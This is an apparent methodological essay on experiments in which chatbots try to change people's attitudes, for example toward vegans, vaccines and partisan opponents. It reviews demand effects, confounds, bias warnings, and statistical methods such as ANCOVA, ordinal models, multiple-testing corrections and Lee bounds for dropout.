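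A blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), relays a less reassuring explanation from a researcher named Sood, that demand effects are missing only because people who take online surveys aren't paying attention. Mummolo and Peterson's checks give this some support, since many participants could not identify a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier. If Sood is right, demand effects could still appear in chatbot studies, because someone who has typed six replies to a bot has probably been paying attention.

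Chatbot studies also give participants stronger hints about what the researchers expect to find. Mummolo and Peterson argue that participants in a typical survey experiment would have to work out what the other groups saw before they could help confirm the hypothesis. Martin wouldn't, because his chatbot argues in one direction and he answers the same question before and after the chat. Many researchers defend asking twice by citing Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), who concluded that worries about it can largely be dismissed. But *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

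Estimates of experimenter demand bias from other fields are mostly small but vary widely. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) tested 11 classic tasks, mostly from economics, and found that the bias was probably at most 0.13 standard deviations on average. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues, and found an average effect of 0.21. The effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.46, where people defy the researchers, to 0.89, so the average is a poor guide to any one experiment.

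*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* had 2,254 participants from Prolific. One of its experiments, the closest match to a study of openness, tested a way of changing attitudes toward groups. Participants who learned the hypothesis believed the study was testing it, but their attitudes were no different from those of other participants.

Even small demand effects could matter here. If good-reasons ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a bias of 0.13 standard deviations is about 0.2 points, which is most of the wizards' 0.27. This is closer to a worst case than a best guess, because ordinary hints should usually have less effect than being told the hypothesis outright. A larger sample wouldn't reduce the bias, and with about 450 people in each group, a bias of 0.13 standard deviations alone would reach the usual threshold for statistical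 significance about half the time.

### Ways to reduce them

A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with such effects. For a chatbot study, that mainly means giving every group a task that looks the same to participants. If everyone discusses veganism with a chatbot, nobody can tell from the task alone that theirs is the version the researchers hope will work.

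Researchers can also hide the study's purpose by recruiting for "a study of conversations with chatbots", which is true, and putting the good-reasons question among similar ones about cyclists, landlords and people who homeschool. Mummolo and Peterson think elaborate deception may be unnecessary, and a vague but honest description avoids the ethical problem.

A stronger remedy is an obfuscated follow-up, a later survey that participants don't connect with the experiment. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, invited people back after about a month through a different researcher account. The survey had a new layout, new colours and some unrelated questions. Participants who don't recognize the study have no reason to please the people who ran it. The wish to please is therefore an unlikely explanation for an effect that persists, but a missing effect is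 ambiguous, because a real one may have faded.

When doubts remain, researchers can measure how much participants change their answers to suit them. In the method that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth propose, some participants in each group, chosen at random, read that the researchers expect high ratings, and others read that they expect low ones. Suppose the chatbot group averages 4.6 when told to expect high ratings and 4.4 when told low, and the control group averages 4.1 and 4.0. If ordinary hints are no stronger than these instructions, the real effect lies between 4.4 − 4.1 = 0.3 and 4.6 − 4.0 = 0.6, so demand could explain part of the result but not all of it. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) pushed the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions, as a dishonest researcher might. They found no evidence that this could eliminate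 or reverse the effects in four classic experiments.

Researchers should ask people at the end what they thought the study was about, which takes little effort, but they shouldn't compare those who guessed correctly with those who didn't. Someone whose view of vegans has really improved may guess from that change that the study was about improving views of vegans. The correct guessers would then show a larger change even if nobody had tried to please the researchers.

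### Is it the conversation or the information?

A chatbot usually gives people more to read than the control group gets, and this alone might explain its success. Altay and colleagues faced this problem in *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021). Their chatbot, which predates current language models, let users pick questions about the vaccines from a menu, then displayed prepared answers and follow-up questions. According to CNRS's *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, the questions came from surveys on why people hesitate to get vaccinated, and vaccine specialists approved the answers.

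Healthcare in Europe's *Addressing coronavirus vaccine hesitancy* reports results for 338 people who used the chatbot and 305 who read a short paragraph. Among chatbot users, the number with positive views rose by 37% and refusals fell by 20% after a few minutes, while the control group barely changed. The 20% is a relative fall, since the share of chatbot users who did not intend to get vaccinated went from 36% to 29%, or 7 percentage points.

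The control paragraph had about 90 words, so the groups differed in much more than access to a chatbot. Chatbot users read more, spent longer and chose what to read. They could also ask the bot why they should trust it and get a prepared answer. Each difference is a confound for the claim that chatting itself made people more favourable.

Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, set out to separate them. They recruited 716 British adults who had earlier said they were against the vaccines or neutral about them. The researchers translated and updated the French material and divided it into 20 dialogues of 200 to 500 words. All participants first read the same statement about who the researchers were and why they had no commercial interest in the matter. Each participant then read four dialogues, which people in one group chose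 themselves and people in the other were given at random.

| Intends to get vaccinated? | Chose, before | Chose, after | Random, before | Random, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 194 | 167 | 189 | 150 |
| Undecided | 93 | 107 | 95 | 124 |
| Yes | 70 | 83 | 75 | 85 |

Choosing made no detectable difference. Refusals fell by 27 among those who chose and by 39 among those who didn't, and attitudes to the vaccines improved about equally in both groups. Overall, the share of refusals fell from 53% to 44%, slightly more than with the French chatbot.

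The experiment is good evidence that choice adds little, but weaker evidence that the information worked, because every group received it. Altay and colleagues' control group hardly changed, which suggests that answering the questions twice does not improve attitudes by itself. But those participants were French and had read one paragraph, whereas the British participants had read up to 2,000 words in favour of vaccination and could easily guess what the researchers hoped for. The experiment also can't show how much the amount of reading or the trust statement mattered, because both were the same for everyone.

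An earlier study of genetically modified food, which Brand and Stafford describe, had a similar result. Its chatbot improved attitudes more than a short description or a statement of the scientific consensus did, but not more than a page listing all the common worries with replies. People spent longer on that page than with the chatbot. They did use the chatbot sensibly, though, since for three of the four arguments, the people who looked at each one tended to be those who had been most negative on that point.

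Participants in these studies had only a limited form of conversation, because they picked questions from a menu and couldn't type their own worries and get replies. That ability is the main thing a language model can add, and Walter's experiments tested it using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### What a chatbot adds to a page of arguments

In Walter's first experiment, a representative sample of 811 American adults rated their opinion of US support for Ukraine from 1 (stop it) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). Walter excluded people who answered 4 (keep support at its current level). The rest could talk to a chatbot for six minutes. One version of the chatbot tried to bring people to the middle of the scale, using fact-checked arguments for each side.

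Walter called the other version neutral. Using it made sense, because a control group that waited or talked about something else would not have thought about Ukraine. But its instructions were to make participants feel validated and leave with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance", and an earlier draft by Walter describes it as a chatbot that "confirms participants' existing views". Some of the difference between the groups might therefore come from this chatbot agreeing with people and making them more fixed in their views.

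People who talked to the persuading chatbot ended up 0.39 points closer to the middle than those who talked to the control, an agreeing chatbot. This is a standardized effect of about 0.42, although most people in both groups gave the same answer as before. The agreeing chatbot probably contributed little to this difference, because the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative stayed the same in its group, while it shrank by 15% in the persuading chatbot's group.

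Walter gives several reasons to think the result was not a demand effect. It is about three times as large as the 0.13 that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth estimated, and it was still significant in the disguised follow-up, which 70% of participants completed. Walter also argues that it was unclear which answer would please the researcher, because participants could just as well have thought that standing firm was admirable. This last reason is the weakest, because participants could probably tell which answer the researcher wanted after a chatbot had spent six minutes recommending the middle option.

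The second experiment, with 838 participants, compared a chatbot with the alternatives an organization might actually use. Participants said whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year and were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group talked to the chatbot. The second talked to a person from the other side of the debate, who was offered $1 for changing the participant's opinion. The third read the same list of arguments that the chatbot and the paid persuaders were given.

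| Outcome | Chatbot | Paid human | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the middle of the scale | Fell (p = 0.016) | No significant change (p = 0.143) | Fell most (p < 0.001) |
| Belief that opponents share one's moral values | Rose by 2.9 points out of 100 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Understanding of someone with the opposite opinion | No significant change | Fell | Fell |
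| Enjoyment | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Feeling that it addressed one's own concerns | Highest | Lower | Lower |

The three did not differ significantly from one another in how far they moved people toward the middle. Walter's summary says that all three reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points, but the humans' reduction could be due to chance.

The reductions for the chatbot and the text are also less secure than they look, because this experiment had no group that received neither. Walter again excluded everyone who started in the middle. Someone who is really undecided might tick 3 the first time and 4 the second, and would count as having moved to the middle. Someone who ticked 4 the first time and would have ticked 3 the second was not there to balance this. Some of the movement would therefore have happened anyway. The paid persuaders give a hint of it. They moved 0.12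 points toward the middle themselves, and the people they were trying to persuade did not move significantly further. (Persuading may also have changed the persuaders, who had read arguments for both sides.)

The chatbot's advantage over the text was therefore in how people felt about the experience and perhaps about their opponents. The understanding question is the most relevant to openness. Reading the arguments lowered people's reported understanding of their opponents, while talking to the chatbot did not detectably lower it. People who had read a bare list of reasons may have found it harder to imagine someone being moved by them. The differences in the table need some caution, because most compare each group with its own earlier answers and not with the other groups. In the Ukraine experiment, understanding was higher after the persuading chatbot than after the agreeing one, but warmth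 and the belief in shared morals were not.

When participants could give some of a $1 bonus to an opponent, all three groups gave 20 to 25 cents on average, with no significant difference.

Enjoyment did not predict who changed their position, which fits what Farag and colleagues found with the wizards. People who said they had learned something new moved further, as did people who trusted the source. The chatbot used a median of five arguments per conversation and the humans three, but people who got more arguments from the chatbot moved less. Walter suggests that the extra arguments added little new information and put people off. People's resistance may also have led to the extra arguments, since a chatbot will keep producing them for someone who keeps rejecting them.

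The recruitment site Prolific required Walter to tell people in the human-partner group in advance that they would be talking to a person. Before the conversation began, they differed from the other groups in their warmth toward opponents, belief in shared morals and willingness to compromise, apparently because they expected to meet an opponent. Researchers who use a human partner should ask the first set of questions before they mention the partner, if the recruitment site allows it.

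### Who is speaking and what is said

People usually learn someone's party and opinions together. An American who hears that someone is a Republican can guess that person's position on gun control, so a conversation with a member of the other party is normally also a disagreement. If the conversation changes how people feel, the cause could be the person's party or their opinions. Researchers can use a chatbot to separate the two because they can give it any party and any opinion.

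Kim, Seckin and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. Participants picked a political issue that mattered to them and wrote their position. Each then had up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1, which spoke as a member of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with their position. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a chatbot speaking as a Republican who also opposed them.

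The main outcome was affective polarization, or how much more warmly participants felt toward their own party than toward the other one. This gap averaged 47.5 points on the feeling thermometer beforehand. The table shows how much the gap afterwards differed from that of people whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot's party and stance | Difference in the gap | Main reason |
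|---|---|---|
| Own party, agrees | (baseline) | |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | Colder toward own party (−2.3) |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | Warmer toward other party (+4.3) |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | Warmer toward other party (+2.3) |

The effect of disagreement depended on the chatbot's party. When the chatbot belonged to the participant's own party, disagreeing made the gap 3.1 points smaller. When it belonged to the other party, disagreeing made the gap 2.3 points larger than agreeing did (−3.0 against −5.3). An experiment with only one of these parties would have missed half of this result and might have mistaken the other half for a general rule. Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to surprise, since a Democrat doesn't expect a Republican to agree or a fellow Democrat to disagree.

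One of the two surprising chatbots narrowed the gap by making people like their opponents more, and the other by making them like their own side less. Anyone who wants to open minds will probably prefer the first. Both also made people think the parties stood closer together on the issue, by 9.6 points for the agreeing opponent and 4.6 for the disagreeing ally. Participants' own positions did not become detectably more or less extreme.

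A chatbot built to present the other side is most like the disagreeing opponent in the last row, and the evidence for that row is weak. The effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. They suspect that the effect came partly from the instruction to stay civil. This check is also imperfect, because the people who noticed the stance in one group may differ from those who noticed it in another.

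The experiment had no neutral control. Kim and colleagues used the agreeing ally as the baseline because people mostly talk politics with allies who agree with them. That baseline is reasonable for comparing an unusual conversation with a usual one. But the agreeing ally may itself have widened the gap, so some of the −3.1 or −5.3 may reflect harm from the ally rather than benefit from the other chatbots. A fifth group that talked about holidays would have helped to separate the two. The 2.3-point difference between the two opponents isn't affected because it doesn't involve the baseline.

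The design is better protected against demand effects than most. Everyone had a political conversation with a partisan chatbot, so to produce the pattern in the table, participants would have had to guess which combination of party and stance the researchers wanted. At least four weeks later, 1,627 of them (82%) completed a survey that looked like an unrelated study. By then, the differences in warmth between the groups were no longer significant. The only remaining effect was that people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from their own position. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the fading is equally consistent with a real but short-lived change and with answers shaped by the conversation people had just had.

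These results do not necessarily conflict with *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, which found no detectable difference between counterarguments from allies and those from opponents, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Participants in that experiment judged whether people on the other side of an issue have valid reasons, while those in Kim and colleagues' study reported how they feel about the parties, which a party label is more likely to affect.

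### When people think the chatbot is biased

People also have beliefs about the chatbot itself. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether these matter by changing what people read before the conversation while keeping the chatbot's instructions the same. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 tried to talk them out of it over three turns.

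Participants first saw one of four screens. The control screen was blank. A general warning said that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them. A light partisan warning said that the model's training data favoured the party the participant opposed. A heavy partisan warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to object to.

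On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. The heavy warning made the drop 0.34 points, or 28%, smaller than in the control group. It also reduced the share of firm believers who completely reversed their view, from 34% to 22%. There was no detectable difference between how Democrats and Republicans responded.

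Two findings count against the idea that participants simply took the warnings as a hint that they were supposed to resist. Both partisan warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than the general warning did, even though it also advised caution. People who had read the heavy warning also wrote more and argued more during the conversation, which they didn't need to do if they only wanted to give the expected answer at the end.

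DiGiuseppe and Robison conclude that most of the persuasion survived. That depends on how much of the 1.20-point fall was persuasion, which they can't tell because they had no group that answered twice without a conversation. They chose people who already agreed with a mistaken belief, and some of them would have agreed less strongly the second time even without the chatbot. If this accounted for 0.2 points of the fall, the chatbot's real effect would be 1.00 and the heavy warning would have removed 34% of it.

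The experiment was about correcting factual beliefs, so it doesn't show that a warning would have the same effect on the good-reasons rating. It does show that groups can differ in how biased they think the chatbot is, which researchers could overlook. When a study compares an opposing chatbot with an agreeing one, the opposing one may do worse than it would on its arguments alone because people see it as more biased, as they did in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Researchers can check by asking every participant, after the main questions, how biased the chatbot seemed and in which direction.

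## Turning ratings into an estimate of the effect

After the conversations, researchers have a first and a final rating from most participants and want a single number for the chatbot's effect. There are three common ways to calculate it, and they can give different results. In this invented experiment, Martin and three other meat-eaters are randomly assigned to the opposing chatbot, and four more to a chatbot that makes small talk. All eight rate how much they agree that vegans have good reasons.

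| Group | First ratings | Final ratings | Average first rating | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing chatbot | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 5, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Small talk | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 |

Each row lists people in the same order, so Martin, who comes first in the chatbot group, went from 3 to 5.

### Three estimates from the same answers

The simplest estimate ignores the first ratings and compares the average final ratings:

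5 − 5 = 0

The second compares the average change scores:

(5 − 4) − (5 − 5) = 1

The third compares the final ratings after adjusting for where people started:

(5 − 5) − a × (4 − 5) = a

Here, a is how much higher people's final ratings tend to be for each extra point on their first rating, within the same group. In both groups, people who started 2 points higher finished 1 point higher on average, so a is 0.5 and the estimated effect is also 0.5.

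In a real study, software finds a by fitting an equation that Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, recommend:

final rating = constant + a × first rating + b × group

The group is 1 for the chatbot and 0 for the control, and b is the effect. For the eight people above, the constant is 2.5, and both a and b are 0.5. Statisticians call this method analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA. The other two estimates are special cases in which a is fixed at 0 (final ratings) or 1 (change scores).

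The three answers differ because the chatbot group happened to start a point lower. Comparing final ratings ignores this and makes the chatbot look less effective than it was. Change scores overcorrect, because people with unusually low first ratings tend to rise anyway. Vickers and Altman describe an actual trial in which 52 people with shoulder pain had either real or sham acupuncture. The group given real acupuncture started with better scores, so the change scores understated the benefit. The adjusted estimate was 12.7 points on a 100-point scale.

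Random assignment makes such imbalances cancel out over many experiments, so all three methods are right on average. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, confirmed this by simulating 10,000 experiments under each of nine sets of conditions, with 50 people per group. The methods differ in precision, which depends on r, the correlation between first and final ratings. If both ratings are equally spread out, the number of people needed is proportional to:

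- 1 for final ratings
- 2 × (1 − r) for change scores
- 1 − r² for adjusted final ratings

With a correlation of 0.6, a trial that needs 85 people when it compares only final ratings needs 68 with change scores and 54 with adjustment. If the correlation is below 0.5, change scores are worse than ignoring the first rating. Adjustment is therefore the best default, and recent studies of chatbots use it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, adjusted for people's first attitude when they compared AI with debaters and professional fundraisers. Researchers should choose their method before they see the results.

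Without random assignment, none of the three methods is reliable. Suppose the small-talk group signed up a month later and contains people who always rate vegans a point higher. If that gap would have stayed the same without any conversation, the change scores would be right and the adjusted estimate wrong. If both groups would instead have drifted toward the same average, the change scores would be wrong. We can't tell from the ratings which of these is true. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) gives this warning in its title, and it applies to Farag and colleagues, who compared change scores without describing random assignment.

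A more common mistake is to test each group against its own first ratings and conclude that the chatbot worked because only its group changed significantly. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*, show that this can produce a false result half the time. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, ratings in both groups rise by the same amount, and each group has a 50% chance of showing a significant rise. The chance that exactly one does is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. With three groups, the chance that some but not all show a significant rise is 75%. Several of Walter's comparisons between a chatbot, a paid human and a text were of this kind.

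### What can go wrong with a seven-point answer

#### People who have no room to rise

In the study by Farag and colleagues, some participants started with the most favourable answer (30.5% for morality, 14.7% for good reasons), so their ratings could not rise. A rough calculation suggests that this limit explains only part of the wizards' better result on good reasons.

Suppose a conversation would raise both ratings by 0.35 points on average if the scale had no top. People already at the top can't go higher, so the average rise would be 0.35 × 0.853, or 0.30, for good reasons and 0.35 × 0.695, or 0.24, for morality. People one step below the top also have little room to rise, and leaving them out too lowers the figures to 0.21 and 0.15. The wizards' lead over the control group was 0.27 for good reasons and 0.01 for morality. The gap between the two ratings is much wider than the ceiling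 would produce, though some of it may be due to chance because the control group was so small.

The problem remains on a scale with more steps. Hackenburg and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started at the 25th percentile of agreement and 3.7 points among those who started at the 75th. They suggest that people who already agreed had less room to change.

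#### Low ratings that rise by themselves

Researchers could recruit only people with low first ratings, who have plenty of room to rise. But some of those people will have given an unusually low answer that day, and their next answer will probably be closer to their usual one. This is regression to the mean. If first and final ratings have the same average and spread, and the conversation has no effect, the expected final rating is:

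average + r × (first rating − average)

If ratings average 4 and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.6, people who first answer 2 will average 4 + 0.6 × (2 − 4), or 2.8, the second time. A study that recruited only such people would find a rise of 0.8 points, more than twice the wizards' 0.35, even if the conversation had no effect. A control group recruited in the same way would rise just as much, so the difference between the groups would still give the correct effect.

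Regression to the mean also makes chatbots seem to work best on the most closed-minded people. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, give a formula for the correlation between people's first rating and their change. If the first and second ratings are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the formula gives −0.45 even if nobody has really changed. To find out whether a chatbot helps closed-minded people more, researchers have to check whether the difference between the chatbot and control groups is larger among people who started low.

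#### Steps of different sizes

Averaging the ratings counts the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, but Martin might move easily from "slightly disagree" to "neither" and reserve "strongly agree" for views he nearly shares. Suppose two people in one group go from 5 to 6, one person in another group of the same size goes from 6 to 7, and everyone else's ratings stay the same. The first group has the larger average rise. But if the step from 6 to 7 represents three times as much change in opinion as the step from 5 to 6, the second group's opinions have moved more.

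Ordinal models avoid this assumption. They treat opinion as varying continuously, with cut-offs that determine which answer a person gives. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, explain how the cut-offs follow from the share of people who give each answer. If opinions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of people answer 1, the first cut-off is at −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below that point.

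The model then estimates how far the chatbot shifts the whole curve. In a version of the formula that Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give in their tutorial, the probability of answer k is:

P(k) = Φ(upper cut-off − shift) − Φ(lower cut-off − shift)

Here Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. Before the conversations in Farag and colleagues' study, 14.7% of participants answered 7 on good reasons and 39.4% answered 6 or 7, which puts the top two cut-offs at about 1.05 and 0.27. If a chatbot shifted opinions by 0.3, the share answering 7 would rise to 1 − Φ(0.75), or about 23%, and the share answering 6 or 7 would rise to about 51%. Software does the reverse, estimating the cut-offs and the shift from the answers, and it can adjust for the first rating at the same time.

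Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) shows that treating ratings as evenly spaced can create false effects, hide real ones and even reverse which group scored higher, and that averaging several questions does not solve the problem. Other statisticians think ordinary methods work well enough on such averages. Most researchers still use those methods. In a sample of 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on how people use computers, Syiem and Velloso found that 319 of 527 tests assumed even spacing. A sensible compromise is to report the average difference, which readers understand easily, and check that an ordinal model leads to the same conclusion.

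The usual ordinal model assumes that the chatbot shifts everyone's opinion by the same amount. Selman et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*, warn that this model can lead to invalid conclusions when the effect varies along the scale. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, advise comparing the full distribution of answers before comparing averages. If one group has more people at both ends of the scale, the averages can hide that difference.

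The change scores in the wizard group faintly show this pattern. A larger share of people raised their good-reasons rating after talking to a wizard than after the holiday chat (35.8% against 12.2%), but a slightly larger share also lowered it (11.7% against 8.2%). The second difference could easily be chance, since 8.2% of the control group is four people. If it were real, the wizards would have put some people off while winning others over.

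Some of the 35.8% of people who gave a higher rating after chatting with a wizard would have done so after any chat, so that figure isn't the share the wizards helped. *Is the treatment beneficial?* (2026) explains that data like these generally can't reveal the share of people a treatment helps, because nobody experiences both conditions. The data can still set limits on it. If the groups were comparable, and leaving chance aside, between 24% (35.8 − 12.2) and 36% of people would have given a higher rating after a wizard chat but not after the holiday chat.

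#### When the question changes its meaning

Martin might start the chat taking "good reasons" to mean reasons that would convince him, and end it taking the phrase to mean reasons that make sense to a vegan. His rating could then rise from 3 to 5 with no change in his opinion of veganism. In an ordinal model, this amounts to lowering all the cut-offs. Schnuerch and colleagues point out that moving every cut-off by the same amount is mathematically equivalent to moving the average opinion in the opposite direction, so no analysis of the ratings can tell the two apart.

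Researchers need an extra question to separate them. For example, they could ask Martin before and after the chat to rate the reasons of an invented man who gave up meat because of a horoscope. Hearing about dairy calves shouldn't make a horoscope seem like a better reason, so if that rating also rises, people have probably begun to use the scale more generously.

### Recalculating the argument bot's result

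Good-reasons ratings changed by an average of 0.22 with the argument bot and 0.08 with the holiday chatbot, and the difference of about 0.14 was not significant. Farag and colleagues published no standard deviations, but readers can estimate them roughly from the shares of people whose ratings rose or fell and the average size of each change.

For the argument bot, 24% rose by an average of 1.5 points and 10.7% fell by an average of 1.31. The variance is the average squared change minus the square of the average change:

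0.24 × 1.5² + 0.107 × 1.31² − 0.22² = 0.675

In the control group, 12.2% rose by an average of 1.33 and 8.2% fell by an average of 1:

0.122 × 1.33² + 0.082 × 1² − 0.081² = 0.291

The square roots give standard deviations of 0.82 and 0.54. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups would typically vary from one repetition of the study to the next, is:

√(0.675 ÷ 150 + 0.291 ÷ 49) = 0.10

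The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is about −0.06 to 0.34. The argument bot may therefore have been slightly less effective than a chat about holidays, or as effective as the wizards appeared to be.

These spreads are slightly too low because the calculation treats everyone whose rating rose as having risen by the same amount. Ratings are whole numbers, so an average rise of 1.5 must include some rises of 1 and some of 2 or more. Even if half were 1 and half were 2, which gives the smallest possible spread, the standard error would increase to about 0.11 and the interval would widen a little.

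The standard error also determines how small an effect the experiment could reliably detect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 to do so in 80% of repetitions). The standard error here is about 0.10, so the effect would have to be about 0.29 (calculated before rounding). An effect half that size would usually have gone undetected. The small control group accounts for more than half of the variance of the estimate. If it had included 150 people, the experiment would have had the same 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.22.

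To have an 80% chance of detecting 0.14 with two groups of equal size, each group needs:

2.8² × (0.675 + 0.291) ÷ 0.14² = about 390 people

That assumes ratings vary as little in the control group as they did after the holiday chat. Changes in ratings would probably vary more after a neutral conversation about veganism. If those changes varied as much as the argument bot's, each group would need about 540 people. Roughly 500 per group is a reasonable plan, and *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* had about that many. If first and final ratings had a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first rating would lower the number needed to about 400. But the 0.14 is very uncertain, so it would be better to plan around the smallest difference that would make the chatbot worth using.

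Estimated the same way, the wizards' lead over the control group was 0.27, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.49. The difference between the wizards and the argument bot was 0.13, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.34. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment does not show that the wizards were better than the bot, even though only the wizards' result was significant.

### One significant result out of nine

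Farag and colleagues compared three groups with the control on three outcomes, so the wizards' significant result came from one of nine tests. If none of the conversations had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The tests share a control group and some participants, so the true chance is probably somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

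The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 9 = 0.0056. The wizards' result, with a p-value of about 0.02 in the reconstructed figures, doesn't pass. It would also fail the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a less strict method that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results a study calls significant. This procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.0056, the second smallest with twice that, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. A result passes if its own p-value, or any larger one, is no higher than its threshold. The wizards' p-value is above 0.0056, and the other eight are all above 0.05, so none of the nine results passes.

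If the researchers had named the wizards' effect on good reasons as their main test in advance, the result would stand without correction. A reader would expect them to care about this comparison most, but they don't say they chose it beforehand, so it is best to treat the result as promising and test it again.

It also helps to work out how many significant results chance alone would produce. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual human persuaders. In three of them, the human was significantly more persuasive than AI before any correction. Chance would have produced about 16, so these three are no evidence that any human did better than AI.

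### When final answers are missing

The nine tests left out the 63 people in the wizard group who gave no final ratings. The missing answers can't have been better than a rise to 7 or worse than a fall to 1, which puts limits on the result. On a seven-point scale, nobody can move by more than 6 points. The 120 people who answered rose by a net total of 42 points, so the wizards' true average change must lie between:

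(42 − 63 × 6) ÷ 183 = −1.84 and (42 + 63 × 6) ÷ 183 = 2.30

These limits are certain but too wide to be useful. Researchers with access to each person's first rating could narrow them, because somebody who started at 5 can rise by only 2 points. A milder assumption is that the missing people all moved by one point in the same direction. If they all fell, the average would be −0.11 and the wizards' lead over the control group would be −0.20. If they all rose, the average would be 0.57 and the lead would be 0.49. It is unlikely that they all fell, but that scenario shows that missing answers alone could reverse the result.

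A method known as Lee bounds gives a narrower range by assuming that anyone who would finish the study after talking to a wizard would also finish it after a chat about holidays. About 66% of the wizard group gave final ratings, compared with about 98% of the control group, so roughly a third of the control group's answers come from people who would have left if they had talked to a wizard. Because nobody knows which people those are, the method estimates the effect twice, first without the third of control answers with the lowest change scores and then without the third with the highest.

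| Control answers removed | Control average afterwards | Wizards' lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 16 lowest changes | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 16 highest changes | −0.12 | 0.47 |

Under this assumption, the wizards do better even in the worse case, at least among people who would finish either conversation. But 0.11 is only about one standard error, so a result that low could easily be due to chance. The method also relies on random assignment, which this study may not have had. In a follow-up survey by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over humans remained when they bounded their estimates to account for uneven dropout. Similar shares of people had returned after talking to AI and to humans.

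Every study should at least report how many people in each group gave final answers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment in which an AI assistant sometimes brought up universal basic income, gives response rates of 81.2%, 81.2% and 81.3% for its three groups. Groups with equal response rates can still lose different kinds of people. For example, a blunt chatbot might drive away its angriest opponents, while a dull one loses just as many people to boredom. The researchers also tested whether 20 characteristics recorded beforehand predicted dropout differently in each group, and found no sign that they did. If either check had failed, they planned in advance to give extra weight to participants who resembled the missing people.

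## Predicting final ratings from transcripts

The estimates so far use only people's ratings, not what they said. Chatbot designers also want to know which parts of a conversation matter, and one way to find out is to use software to compare many transcripts with the ratings that followed. Zhou and colleagues did this with conversations from the Opening Up Minds project, trying to predict a participant's final good-reasons rating from the transcript alone.

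Zhou and colleagues used 542 conversations, 149 about Brexit, 189 about vaccination and 204 about veganism. By their count, 99 were with a wizard, but Farag and colleagues reported 120 wizard conversations with final ratings, and neither paper explains the difference. Zhou and colleagues also describe the original 183 conversations as a mixture of human and chatbot conversations, although Farag and colleagues say that wizards held all of them. A gap of 21 conversations hardly matters among 542, but anyone who wants to analyse the wizard conversations separately would need to find out which ones they are.

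### From a transcript to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues first turned each transcript into a list of features, which are measurable properties of the text. They used simple rules to measure some features, such as whether a message contains thanks or a hedge ("likely", "suggest"), how often the speaker says "I", and how many geographical terms appear. They used GPT-4 to label features that word lists tend to miss, such as whether a message contains a genuine question, refutes a point or insults somebody. GPT-4 also read each conversation as a whole and gave its arguments a single mark out of 10. Apart from that mark, GPT-4's labels agreed with human ones at least 86% of the time, and more than 95% of the time for most features.

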